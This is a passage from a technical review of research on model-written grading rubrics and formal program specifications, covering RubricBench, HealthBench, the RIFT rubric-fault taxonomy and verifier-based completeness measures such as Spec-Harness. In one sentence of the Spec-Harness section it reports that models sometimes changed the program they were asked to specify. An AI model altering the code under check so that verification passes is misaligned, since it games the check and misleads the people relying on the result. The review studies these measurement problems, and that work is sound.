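*RubricBench* calls unmatched items "hallucinations", but many of them may be sensible, because the experts' rubrics are short by design and the reviewer removed items that the annotators didn't agree on. The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each item was. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the models' items and 10.1% of the experts'. This suggests that the models' items were somewhat worse, but by much less than an unmatched rate of about 70% would imply. Sensible items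 can still produce a wrong verdict if they outnumber the few that matter most.

The researchers also measured the gap on pairs they had picked for being difficult. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on *RubricBench* and on three broader benchmarks of human preferences. With its own rubrics, the model scored 59.0% on *RubricBench* and an average of 78.5% on the other three. It scored 87.0% on those three with no rubric, so writing a rubric first made its judgments worse. The broader benchmarks have no expert rubrics, so they can't show whether experts' rubrics would have done better on more typical pairs.

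An expert's rubric is also only one of several that might work well. Sun and colleagues built a bank of about 1,000 criteria by asking a model what distinguished the better answer from the worse one in pairs that people had compared. For each new request, a small trained program picks six criteria and weights them, without access to the answers. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method scored 82.8% on *RubricBench*, compared with 83.1% for the experts' rubrics.

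The two sources often disagreed despite their similar scores. On 26.8% of the pairs, one led to the right choice and the other to the wrong one. In one of these pairs, the user wanted a polite email saying they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The experts' items on completeness favoured a longer email that raised topics the user hadn't asked for, while the bank's criteria favoured the short one that people preferred.

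The bank was learned from more than 36,000 human comparisons, so this result doesn't show that models can match experts unaided. The comparisons came from HelpSteer3, which *RubricBench* also draws on. Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, but the bank may still reflect the tastes of HelpSteer3's labellers. Its criteria against unrequested additions may also help it on *RubricBench*, where the worse answer is often the longer one.

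### How far experts agree with each other

If experts' rubrics disagree, no generated rubric can agree fully with all of them. *RubricBench* merges each pair of rubrics into one, which hides any disagreement between the annotators. Other studies have measured such disagreement.

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases each wrote rubrics for the same ten questions, then used their own rubrics to grade the same answers. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and two rubrics for the same question differed by 3.6 items on average. Two graders' scores for the same answer were within ten points of each other only 46.7% of the time, and one answer got scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

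The researchers also had an LLM judge grade the answers with an automatically generated rubric. Its score was within ten points of a person's 40% of the time, which is nearly as close as people's scores were to each other. When the graders compared the automated rubrics with their own, they judged 96% of the pairs to be either strongly aligned or different but valid. These results are encouraging, but ten questions is a small sample. The automated rubrics were also generated from the same model solutions that the graders could consult, which probably made agreement easier.

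*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics by clinicians with rubrics by OpenAI's o3, using each to rank the same outputs from a clinical AI system. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means two rubrics order three-quarters of the pairs of outputs the same way. In the first four experiments, the median τ ranged from 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and from 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's rubric and o3's. In the last three, the figures were 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between clinicians and o3.

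o3's rubrics caught up with the clinicians' largely because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with one another. This may be because the system's outputs had improved and become harder to rank, but that wouldn't explain why o3's agreement with the clinicians rose slightly.

Experts can disagree even when they use the same rubric. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that disagreement between physicians grading AI answers depended overwhelmingly on the case and very little on which physician was grading. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when important information was missing.

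### Agreement with physicians on HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a common source of expert rubrics. It contains health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. Each rubric item gives positive points for something a good answer should do or negative points for something it should avoid.

In one conversation, a user in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The 14-item rubric gives 10 points for explaining that staff can arrange an urgent transfer, and takes away 10 for suggesting manoeuvres that people in labour can't perform on themselves. Physicians' rubrics can have faults too. This one gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, but takes away 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure in what seems to be the same situation.

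*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on 300 HealthBench conversations. When the model saw only the conversation, its rubrics missed 56% of the physicians' items, and 56% of its own items matched none of theirs. The paper's method finds 20 similar conversations and shows the model the physicians' rubrics for them. This reduced both rates to about 41%, although the model also repeated itself more. The method needs rubrics that experts have already written for similar questions.

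Dhole and Agichtein then used both kinds of rubric to score one physician-written answer per conversation. Across conversations, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 when the model saw only the conversation and 0.545 with RubricRAG.

In another experiment, they trained the model with rewards that depended partly on how similar its rubric items were to the physicians'. Average item similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.521 to 0.551, but the correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics fell from 0.426 to 0.331.

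The physicians' answers also scored much lower under the generated rubrics. On average, they earned only 37% of the available points even under the physicians' rubrics, and −4% under the rubrics Qwen3-14B wrote from the conversation alone. A likely reason is that the model sometimes assigned negative points to good behaviour. For the labour question, its rubric deducted 5 points from any answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care".

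Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, published in October, used a stronger model and a more elaborate procedure:

1. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose items best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's.
2. It adds items for requirements the rubric has missed and for flaws in trial answers that the rubric would overlook.
3. It removes items that the weak model's answers pass clearly more often than the strong model's, along with items that an evasive answer could satisfy.
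4. It repeats the second and third steps once.

The researchers tested the rubrics on 1,704 HealthBench questions, using eight new answers to each from models that hadn't supplied the earlier examples. The average correlation between the rankings produced by the generated rubrics and the physicians' rankings was 0.339 for the selected first draft and 0.388 for the final rubric. The best competing method reached 0.365. Pooling the items from all five drafts gave 0.367, but the pooled rubrics averaged about 90 items, compared with 23 for Rubricon's.

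Rubricon's 0.388 is lower than RubricRAG's 0.545, but the two figures measure different things. Dhole and Agichtein compared scores across conversations, so their correlation can be fairly high if both rubrics give low scores to answers on the same difficult questions. Tkachenko and colleagues compared several answers to the same question, which is closer to what someone needs when choosing between answers. Their figure may still be somewhat too high, because GPT-5.1 saw a physician's example answer before it wrote each rubric.

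### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

There is little sign that models' rubrics have improved on *RubricBench*. The best model in the original study, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 60.4% with its own rubrics. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues got 60.3% from GPT-5.4, slightly less than the 61.1% it scored without a rubric. Rubricon scored 59.8%, but Tkachenko and colleagues counted only comparisons in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10, about half of the total. None of these studies used the strongest models released since.

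In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues had three newer models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, write rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. Most differences between the models were not statistically significant on four existing measures, including item matching and rank correlation.

In a different test, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, make small edits to its answers so that they met every item on a generated rubric, then counted how many more of the physicians' items the edited answers met. Qwen's rubrics led to no improvement, and Claude Opus 5's led to a small but statistically significant one. Editing answers to fail the generated items had a much larger effect, making them fail many of the physicians' items too. These rubrics therefore seem more useful for detecting that answers have got worse than for showing how to improve them.

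*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) suggests that newer models can write most of the items an expert would, but that picking those items out from the rest of what they generate is harder. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rubrics for legal reviews of business documents, searching the documents in several ways, such as going through each contract clause or following a company's name from one document to another. On four test tasks, each with 58 to 73 expert items, the combined pool of generated items covered 87.6% of the experts' items. Adding a new way of searching raised coverage by 6 to 10 points, while generating more items in the same ways added at most 1.5.

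When the researchers used the experts' list to choose items from the pool, 60 items were enough to reach the full 87.6% coverage. When they ranked the pool without that list, the top 60 covered only 34.9%. The test was very small, with only four tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol decided which items matched without anyone checking its decisions. The ranking method was also crude. It favoured items that resembled many others in the pool, so an important requirement that appeared only once would rank near the bottom. A better method might recover much of the lost coverage.

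## Finding faults in a rubric without an expert's version

Many rubrics have no expert's version to compare them with. Evaluators can still test a rubric's reliability, which is whether graders who use it reach the same scores. Its validity, which is whether the scores measure what they should, is harder to establish. Some evidence of validity comes from checking what the items require and whether better answers score higher.

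*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways rubrics go wrong, and its current version lists nine faults. An earlier version listed eight, including "low signal", which is still worth checking for even though the revision dropped it.

As an example, suppose a shop asks for a polite email of at most 100 words. It should tell customers that delivery will be free on orders of 50 or more from 1 July, and give the helpline number from an attached contact sheet. A model writes this rubric:

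| Item | Points | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The tone is appropriate. | 3 | Subjective: nothing says what counts as appropriate |
| It gives the start date and the minimum order. | 4 | Bundled: two requirements share one score |
| The helpline number is correct. | 2 | Ungrounded: the rubric doesn't give the number |
| The tone suits customers. | 3 | Redundant: it repeats the first item |
| It names at least five benefits of the change. | 6 | Hackable: padding earns the points |
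| It is written as an email. | 2 | Low signal: nearly every attempt passes |
| (no item on length) | 0 | Missing: the request sets a limit of 100 words |

### Whether graders reach the same score

Subjective, bundled and ungrounded items make scores harder to reproduce. If an email has the right date but no minimum order, one grader may give all 4 points for the second item and another none. A grader without the contact sheet can only guess whether the number is right. The fixes are to score the date and the minimum order separately, put the number in the rubric, and replace "appropriate" with something a grader can look for, such as a greeting and a sign-off.

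The basic test of reliability is to grade the same answers several times, with one model and then with others, and compare the verdicts on each rubric item. The test should also vary which items the judge sees together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the verdict on one item can shift with the other items in the prompt, even for the same answer. A majority vote over several runs helps, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that each extra vote helps less than the last.

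*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) used the GER-Eval framework to test how consistently models apply rubrics they wrote themselves. Five models, all now old, scored texts from four datasets twice, once with example scores in the prompt and once without. The two sets of scores agreed between 41% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, with a median of about 70%.

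The highest figure was 92%, for GPT-4o on summaries of biomedical papers. But the correlation between its two sets of scores there was only 0.53, perhaps because it gave most of the summaries similar scores.

Siro and colleagues also had models apply each other's rubrics. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in scores come mostly from the answers and near 0 when they come mostly from the judges or from noise. On dialogue, the correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across the items in Llama 3.3's rubric and from 0.40 to 0.78 across those in GPT-4o's. On biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every item in both rubrics.

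The paper concludes that each model has its own "evaluation dialect", but the dialogue results suggest that this depends heavily on the subject. The biomedical rubrics had items on accuracy and terminology, which take medical knowledge to score. Models that know different things could easily score such items differently, especially if the rubric doesn't supply the facts.

### Whether the items ask for the right things

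To find missing items, a reviewer can list the request's requirements and check that an item covers each one. Doing this shows that the shop's rubric omits the word limit. To find redundant items, Qi and colleagues suggest removing an item and checking whether anything besides the points changes. The item "the tone suits customers" is redundant because the rubric would still check the tone without it.

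The current taxonomy has three more content faults. The criterion "It apologises for the higher prices" would be misaligned, because it assumes a price rise that isn't happening. The criterion "It opens with 'Dear valued customer'" would be rigid, because the shop would accept other greetings. The shop's rubric also has miscalibrated weights, because an email that leaves out both the date and the minimum order can still score 16 out of 20.

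A measure called the content validity ratio summarises whether reviewers think an item is essential. If *n* of *N* reviewers do, the ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

The ratio runs from −1, when no reviewer thinks the item is essential, to 1, when all of them do. If one of five reviewers thought naming five benefits was essential, the ratio for that item would be (1 − 2.5)/2.5 = −0.6.

Qi and colleagues tested this and other measures by planting faults in rubrics for professional and command-line tasks, much as mutation testing plants faults in programs. They damaged about half of the items in each rubric. GPT-5.5 then rated the items from the viewpoints of five experts suited to the task. For a report on how ambulance crews handled heart attacks, the experts included a cardiologist and a documentation auditor.

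The average ratio fell by 2.8 standard deviations when the planted faults made items hackable, by 2.0 when they made items rigid, and by 1.9 when they made items misaligned. A panel of three other models gave similar results, so the drop doesn't depend on GPT-5.5. But the faults were artificial, and five roles given to one model are not as independent as five people.

Other faults were harder to detect. Deleting items left the remaining ones looking as good as before, and the clearest sign was a shorter rubric, which someone who has only the incomplete version can't notice. Ungrounded items barely changed any measure. Merging items raised the average relevance score, so a model that optimised for average relevance could improve its score by merging items.

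### Whether better answers score higher

One way to test the shop's rubric is to score two emails with it. The first is polite, gives the right helpline number and lists five benefits, such as "saves you money" and "costs you less", but it is padded to 150 words and never says when the change starts or which orders qualify. The second meets every requirement and mentions no benefits. The first email scores 16 out of 20 and the second scores 14.

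The repaired rubric puts them in the right order:

| Repaired item | Points | Padded email | Good email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says delivery will be free on orders of 50 or more | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Says the change starts on 1 July | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives the helpline number as 555 0142 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has at most 100 words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a greeting and a sign-off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 10 |

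The repair can make an item more reliable but a worse measure of what the user asked for. Graders will agree more easily about whether an email has a greeting and sign-off than about its tone, but a rude email can have both.

Low-signal items, such as "it is written as an email", add the same points to nearly every answer. In the earlier taxonomy, "low-signal" described whole rubrics that gave similar scores to answers of very different quality. Qi and colleagues tried to detect such rubrics automatically by having GPT-5 mini write four answers to each request and measuring how much the scores varied. This worked little better than chance, perhaps because four answers from one model are often about equally good. A more informative test uses answers with a known difference, such as a good email and a copy with the date removed.

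### How well people and models spot the faults

Three experts developed the taxonomy from 85 rubrics in five collections, two written by people and three generated by models. In the first round, the experts wrote free-form criticisms, which GPT-5.2 grouped into candidate faults. The experts revised the list, used it to label more rubrics over three more rounds, and stopped when they no longer found new kinds of fault.

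For the eight-fault version, pairs of experts agreed 87% of the time on whether a rubric had a given fault, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Kappa was lowest for bundled items (0.54) and highest for low signal (0.86), a fault the revision dropped. These figures are rough because the final labelling round seems to have covered only ten rubrics.

The experts also labelled a separate set of 50 rubrics. They found subjective language in 87% of the generated rubrics and 53% of the human-written ones, and bundled items in 60% of the generated rubrics and 26% of the human-written ones. But 63% of the human-written rubrics were misaligned or rigid, compared with 20% of the generated ones. People seem to write more precise items, but some of those items require more than the request does.

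Qi and colleagues then gave models the eight definitions and had them label the same 50 rubrics. The best result was an F1 of 0.925 for subjective language, from a majority vote over five runs of Gemini 3 Pro. But labelling every rubric subjective would have scored about 0.84, because the experts had called nearly three-quarters of them subjective. Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.2 correctly identified any of the four hackable rubrics. The best automatic method for each of the other six faults scored between 0.64 and 0.78.

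Disagreement between judges was an even weaker sign of a faulty rubric. The researchers had four models use each rubric to choose between pairs of answers, and checked whether the models disagreed more when the rubric was faulty. For seven of the eight faults, disagreement separated faulty rubrics from sound ones barely better than chance. The exception was hackability, which had only four examples. Judges may choose the same answer overall even when they interpret some items differently.

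The number of faults in a rubric is also a weak predictor of whether it leads a judge to the right choice. Rubrics had 3.66 faults on average when the judge's choice differed from people's, and 3.15 when it matched. Which items are faulty and how many points they carry probably matter more.

### Faults in physicians' rubrics

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, September 2026) applied the eight-fault taxonomy to three medical benchmarks. The main one was HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 rubric items written by physicians. GPT-5.4 checked each item for faults, and four other set-ups, using models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, repeated the check.

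| Fault | Share of items flagged by GPT-5.4 | Share flagged by at least three of five judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Bundled | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% | 20.6% |

At least three of the five also found a missing requirement in 89.1% of conversations.

These figures don't reliably estimate how many items are faulty. The judges often disagreed about which items were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. No physicians checked the labels, and some items that looked too strict to a model may reflect medical requirements that the user didn't know to mention. The rubrics also average only about two items per conversation, so it isn't surprising that a model can nearly always think of something to add.

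An experiment on bundled items gives stronger evidence. Dixit and Hosseini split each bundle into separate items with equal shares of its points, then had the same judge regrade the same answers. Suppose a 6-point item requires at least one of three things and an answer has exactly one. The answer gets 6 points before the split and 2 after it. If the item requires all three, the same answer goes from 0 points to 2.

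The scores moved as expected. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge, splitting "at least one of" items lowered scores by 8.4 points out of 100 in the conversations that had them, and splitting "all of" items raised scores by 18.9. Across the whole benchmark, splitting both kinds lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and judge, and left their ranking unchanged. On MentalHealthBench, most scores rose slightly. More than half of the "at least one of" items there are penalties, and splitting a penalty usually makes it smaller.

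This doesn't show that the split versions are better. Suppose an item requires the answer to recommend either calling an ambulance or going straight to an emergency department. A good answer needs only one of these, so splitting the item would take away half its points. Deciding which bundles are mistakes requires clinical judgment, as Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge.

The audit is a good reason not to treat every item in an expert's rubric as correct. A generated rubric can lose marks for leaving out a mistaken item that the expert included. But expert rubrics can have faults and still be much more useful than generated ones, as the 27-point gap on *RubricBench* suggests.

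### Why agreement between judges isn't enough

Agreement among judges isn't enough to show that a rubric or its scores are valid. Every judge that counts correctly would give the padded email 6 points for naming five benefits, and that score would still be misleading. Judges can also agree because they share a mistake.

In Siro and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored biomedical summaries using a human-written rubric, with and without examples in the prompt. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, but their correlation with people's scores was 0.14 without examples and 0.30 with them.

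*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across models. Five models and three people scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of scorers.

| What they scored | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
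| Made-up claims | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two rows, the models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but the models agreed much less with people. The gap was smaller when the requirements were easy to check. Averaging the scores of several models didn't solve the problem, because averaging cancels only the errors that the models don't share.

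Different kinds of judge can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that the two kinds tended to make the same mistakes. Possible reasons include similar training, overly literal readings of items and a reluctance to give top grades.

A judge can also be consistent because it overlooks changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited texts to change either the meaning or only the style. The most consistent judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. They mostly missed edits that made a claim more definite.

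Rewriting a rubric to increase agreement may therefore not make it more accurate, as Han and Kim (2026) showed in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They had five models grade news summaries, found the parts of the rubric that caused the most disagreement, and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them. Agreement between the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), rose by 0.069. Clarifying other parts of the rubric had little effect, so the method had found the wording that divided the models. But the models' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and dialogue, the clarifications had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

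Checking validity therefore requires some human grades, even if nobody has time to write a full rubric. People can grade a small sample of answers item by item, which gives false-acceptance and false-rejection rates for each item. A single overall figure can hide which items the mistakes come from. In an example from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), five of 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of a judge's 85 errors, and errors clustered like this can even raise a reliability score.

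## Measuring how much a specification leaves open

A formal specification has an exact meaning, so a computer can check a program against it without a judge having to interpret the wording. But if the specification allows too much, wrong programs will pass the check.

### What a program verifier proves

Leaving aside the error for negative totals, a specification for the delivery fee could have these two parts:

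- Precondition: the total is 0 or more.
- Postcondition: the fee is 0 if the total is 50 or more, and 5 otherwise.

A program verifier tries to prove that a program satisfies its specification. The claim to prove is written as a Hoare triple, {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, where *P* is the precondition, *C* the program and *Q* the postcondition. *VerusEval* (2026) gives the standard definition: for every input that satisfies *P* and on which *C* finishes, the result satisfies *Q*. The verifier turns this claim into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. A successful proof covers every order total that the precondition allows. Two verifiers appear repeatedly in this research. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and OpenJML checks Java programs against specifications in the Java Modeling Language (JML).

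The proof shows only that the program satisfies the specification as written. If the postcondition is "true", it allows any result, so every program passes, including one that charges 1,000 for every order. A contradictory precondition, such as one requiring the total to be both above 0 and below 0, has the same effect because no input satisfies it, which leaves nothing to check. Such a proof is called vacuous.

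A condition can look meaningful but rule nothing out. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a check that a list's length is at least 0, which is true of every list. In the same paper, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B added checks to correct programs and scored 0.89 for writing checks that ran, 0.63 for checks that held on the correct program, and 0.26 for checks that rejected faulty copies of it.

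Specifications written by experts also leave gaps. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers. IronFleet carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. In 2017, researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the broken system still passed verification.

A partial specification is harder to spot than an empty one. Suppose a model writes only "orders of 50 or more cost 0" as the postcondition for the delivery fee. This postcondition rejects four of the five genuine mutants from the earlier example, because those four each charge for some order of 50 or more. The fifth charges 6 for small orders and survives. The resulting score of 80% is better than the weak test suite's 60%, but the specification allows any fee on orders below 50, including 1,000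 or a negative fee. The score is high because most of the planted faults happen to affect larger orders.

Researchers have tried to measure how completely a specification rules out wrong results, using mutants, altered results and, most recently, proofs.

### Complete against a set of mutants

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses mutants to score postconditions for 420 functions, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 open-source projects. It attaches the postconditions to the function and runs the project's own tests to see whether any postcondition fails, rather than using a verifier.

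Let *m* be the original function, *p* a set of postconditions, and *b*₁ to *b*_q the mutants of *m*. Then

- corr(*m*, *p*) = 1 if *m* passes its tests and every postcondition in *p* holds, and 0 otherwise;
- comp(*m*, *p*) = 1 if corr(*m*, *p*) = 1 and every mutant from *b*₁ to *b*_q violates a postcondition in *p*, and 0 otherwise.

A specification that misses even one mutant scores 0 for completeness, so the partial delivery specification would get no credit. Each function has about 24 mutants on average, some generated by fixed rules and some by a language model, and all of them fail the project's tests.

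Each function has a reference set of postconditions, written to make sure that the task was possible. GPT-5 mini drafted these sets, and its drafts caught all the mutants for 276 of the 420 functions. Two experts completed the sets for the other 144. They also removed another 111 functions for which they couldn't write a complete set, often because of limits in the specification language. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the hardest functions to specify. The reference sets aren't used in scoring, so a model isn't penalized for writing its postconditions differently.

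Five models then wrote postconditions from the code, from its description, or from both. The table averages over these three settings and both languages. The columns for five attempts show how often at least one attempt was good enough.

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, five attempts | Complete, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |
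| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 39.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 22.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 20.4% | 6.4% |

With one attempt, GPT-5 wrote complete specifications for at most 17% of the Python tasks and 43% of the Java tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct specifications more often but complete ones less often, so a benchmark that measured only correctness would have ranked it above GPT-5.

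Misuse of the specification language caused 54% of the incorrect sets that Zhang and Zhai examined. When they added a short guide to the language, GPT-5's correctness rose from 52.0% to 76.7% in the setting with both code and description. Completeness rose only from 29.8% to 40.0%, so the gap between correctness and completeness widened.

In 78% of the incomplete sets they examined, the problem was a loose condition on the returned value. For example, one function computes the distance between two vectors. Claude's postconditions required a non-negative number that is 0 exactly when the vectors are equal. This didn't determine the distance between two different vectors, so a mutant that started the sum of squares at 1 satisfied the postconditions even though it made those distances too large. GPT-5's set caught the mutant by also comparing the result with the distance formula.

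The score depends on which mutants the researchers use. Without the model-written ones, Claude's completeness would have been 29.4% instead of 20.7%. Adding more of the same kinds of mutant has less effect. GPT-5 scored 26.2% on a random 80% of the mutants and 25.5% on all of them. But the mutants may not cover every important mistake, so a specification that catches all of them can still have gaps.

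### Letting the verifier judge the mutants

FormalBench, a benchmark of about 700 Java programs, gives partial credit and uses a verifier in place of tests. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) introduced it with a measure called the completeness rate:

completeness rate = mutants that fail verification ÷ all mutants.

A specification fails to rule out a mutant if the verifier can prove that the mutant satisfies it. According to the paper, equivalent mutants distort the result. A filter now removes most of these, and a manual check of 232 of the remaining mutants found only three that were equivalent.

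The rate covers only specifications that the original program satisfies, so it can make a weak model look excellent. *KBSPEC* (Wang and Sun, 2026) therefore reports a second average that scores every unverified task as 0. The paper tests recent models with a plain prompt, with an earlier tool called SpecGen, and with its own tool, KBSpec, which gives the model notes on what has passed verification before.

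| Model and method | Tasks verified | Completeness, verified tasks only | Completeness, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 10.7% | 85.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.2, SpecGen | 41.6% | 64.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.2, KBSpec | 74.0% | 52.1% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, plain prompt | 5.7% | 94.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, SpecGen | 47.9% | 64.2% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, KBSpec | 62.7% | 63.0% | 39.5% |

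Claude Sonnet 5's 94.3% with a plain prompt covers only the few tasks, probably easy ones, where its specification verified. KBSpec produced verified specifications for far more tasks, but many of the additional ones were weak. With GPT-5.2, 148 of KBSpec's 517 verified specifications rejected fewer than a quarter of the mutants, while 177 rejected at least three-quarters, compared with 60 for the plain prompt. The average over all tasks compares the methods more fairly, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular specification needs that specification's own score.

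### Which clause needs repair?

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, argue that even a specification's own completeness rate is a poor guide to repairing it. Their example is a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model's specification for it has two faults:

- The precondition is too strict. It excludes valid inputs such as "+", which the function should return unchanged.
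- The postcondition is too loose. It requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" is allowed. For any other input, it allows any result.

OpenJML verifies the original code against the specification, which has a completeness rate of 0.36 on 33 mutants. An exact specification gets 0.94 because two of the mutants are equivalent to the original. An empty specification can't reject any mutants, but it still gets 0.09 because the rate counts every failed verification as a rejection, and OpenJML failed to prove a safety check inside some of the mutated code.

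Removing the faulty precondition raises the rate only from 0.36 to 0.39, and that gain comes from one of these unrelated failures. A model trying to improve its specification would have little evidence that it had fixed a real fault, or that the remaining fault was in the postcondition.

Spec-Harness therefore gives four scores:

- postcondition correctness = correct results accepted ÷ correct results checked
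- postcondition completeness = wrong results rejected ÷ wrong results checked
- precondition correctness = valid inputs admitted ÷ valid inputs checked
- precondition completeness = invalid inputs excluded ÷ invalid inputs checked

The correct results come from running a trusted program on five inputs. The wrong results are altered copies of the correct ones, up to five for each input. For a whole number, they are 0 and the numbers 1 or 2 above or below the correct result. Invalid inputs are ones that make the trusted program fail. For each case, the verifier tries to prove that the specification accepts it and also tries to prove that the specification rejects it. Spec-Harness leaves out any case where neither proof succeeds, so a timeout can't count as a rejection.

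We can apply this to the partial delivery specification with orders of 10, 49, 50 and 60. The correct fee for the two smaller orders is 5, so the wrong fees are 3, 4, 6, 7 and 0. The correct fee for the two larger orders is 0, so the wrong fees are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The specification rejects all eight wrong fees for the larger orders and none of the ten for the smaller ones. Its postcondition completeness is therefore 8/18, or 44%, compared with a mutation score of 80%. Its postcondition correctness is 100%, so the clause needs to be tightened, not loosened.

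Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 specifications that had passed verification. Most came from six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rest from two older tools. Of all the specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the program it was supposed to specify. Only 35.6% scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures.

Scoring preconditions separately mattered most for Houdini, one of the older tools. Houdini starts with many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier disproves. But the verifier assumes preconditions are true and never disproves them, so Houdini keeps even contradictory ones. Its specifications passed verification on 94.2% of the tasks in one benchmark, more than any language model's. But across both benchmarks in the study, 90.7% of its verified specifications with a postcondition excluded every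 valid input.

Two people rated 100 specifications by hand. On the 55 for which FormalBench's completeness rate was defined, the rate matched their ranking of completeness more closely (a correlation of 0.72) than Spec-Harness's postcondition score did (0.45). However, only 27% of the rejections the rate counted came from a postcondition that ruled out the mutant, and the rest were timeouts and other failures. The completeness rate may therefore be better for ranking specifications, and Spec-Harness's four scores for deciding what to change.

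Coding agents wrote better specifications when they could see the four scores. On one set of 120 tasks, the share with a specification that verified and scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures rose from 60% to 75% for Codex and from 52% to 62% for Claude Code. The final scores came from examples the agents hadn't seen. However, the share of tasks for which Claude Code verified a specification fell from 86% to 74%, partly because stricter postconditions are harder to prove.

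### When a failed proof is ambiguous

Scoring by proof can also make good specifications look bad. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six models write specifications for the 164 short problems in HumanEval using Rocq, a system that checks proofs written by people or models. To pass, a specification needed a proof that it accepted every known correct result, about 756 per problem. It failed if a model could prove that it accepted any of ten wrong results.

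Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs for all the models in the main comparison. Its own specifications passed on 28.05% of problems, compared with 15.24% for GPT-5's and 14.63% for Claude Opus 4.5's. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

But specifications written and reviewed by experts passed the correct-results part of the test only 30.49% of the time. Many of the failures must therefore reflect Gemini's limits at writing proofs, and its score of 28.05% doesn't show that it specifies programs nearly as well as experts do. Syntax errors also made 22% of Gemini's specifications and 40% of Claude's invalid Rocq.

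The test on wrong results was more lenient. Gemini first judged whether a specification accepted each wrong result, and tried to prove it only if it thought so. No specification that had passed on the correct results failed this test. The specifications may have been strict, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but a loose one could also have passed because Gemini misjudged it or couldn't complete the proof.

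### Proving that only one result is possible

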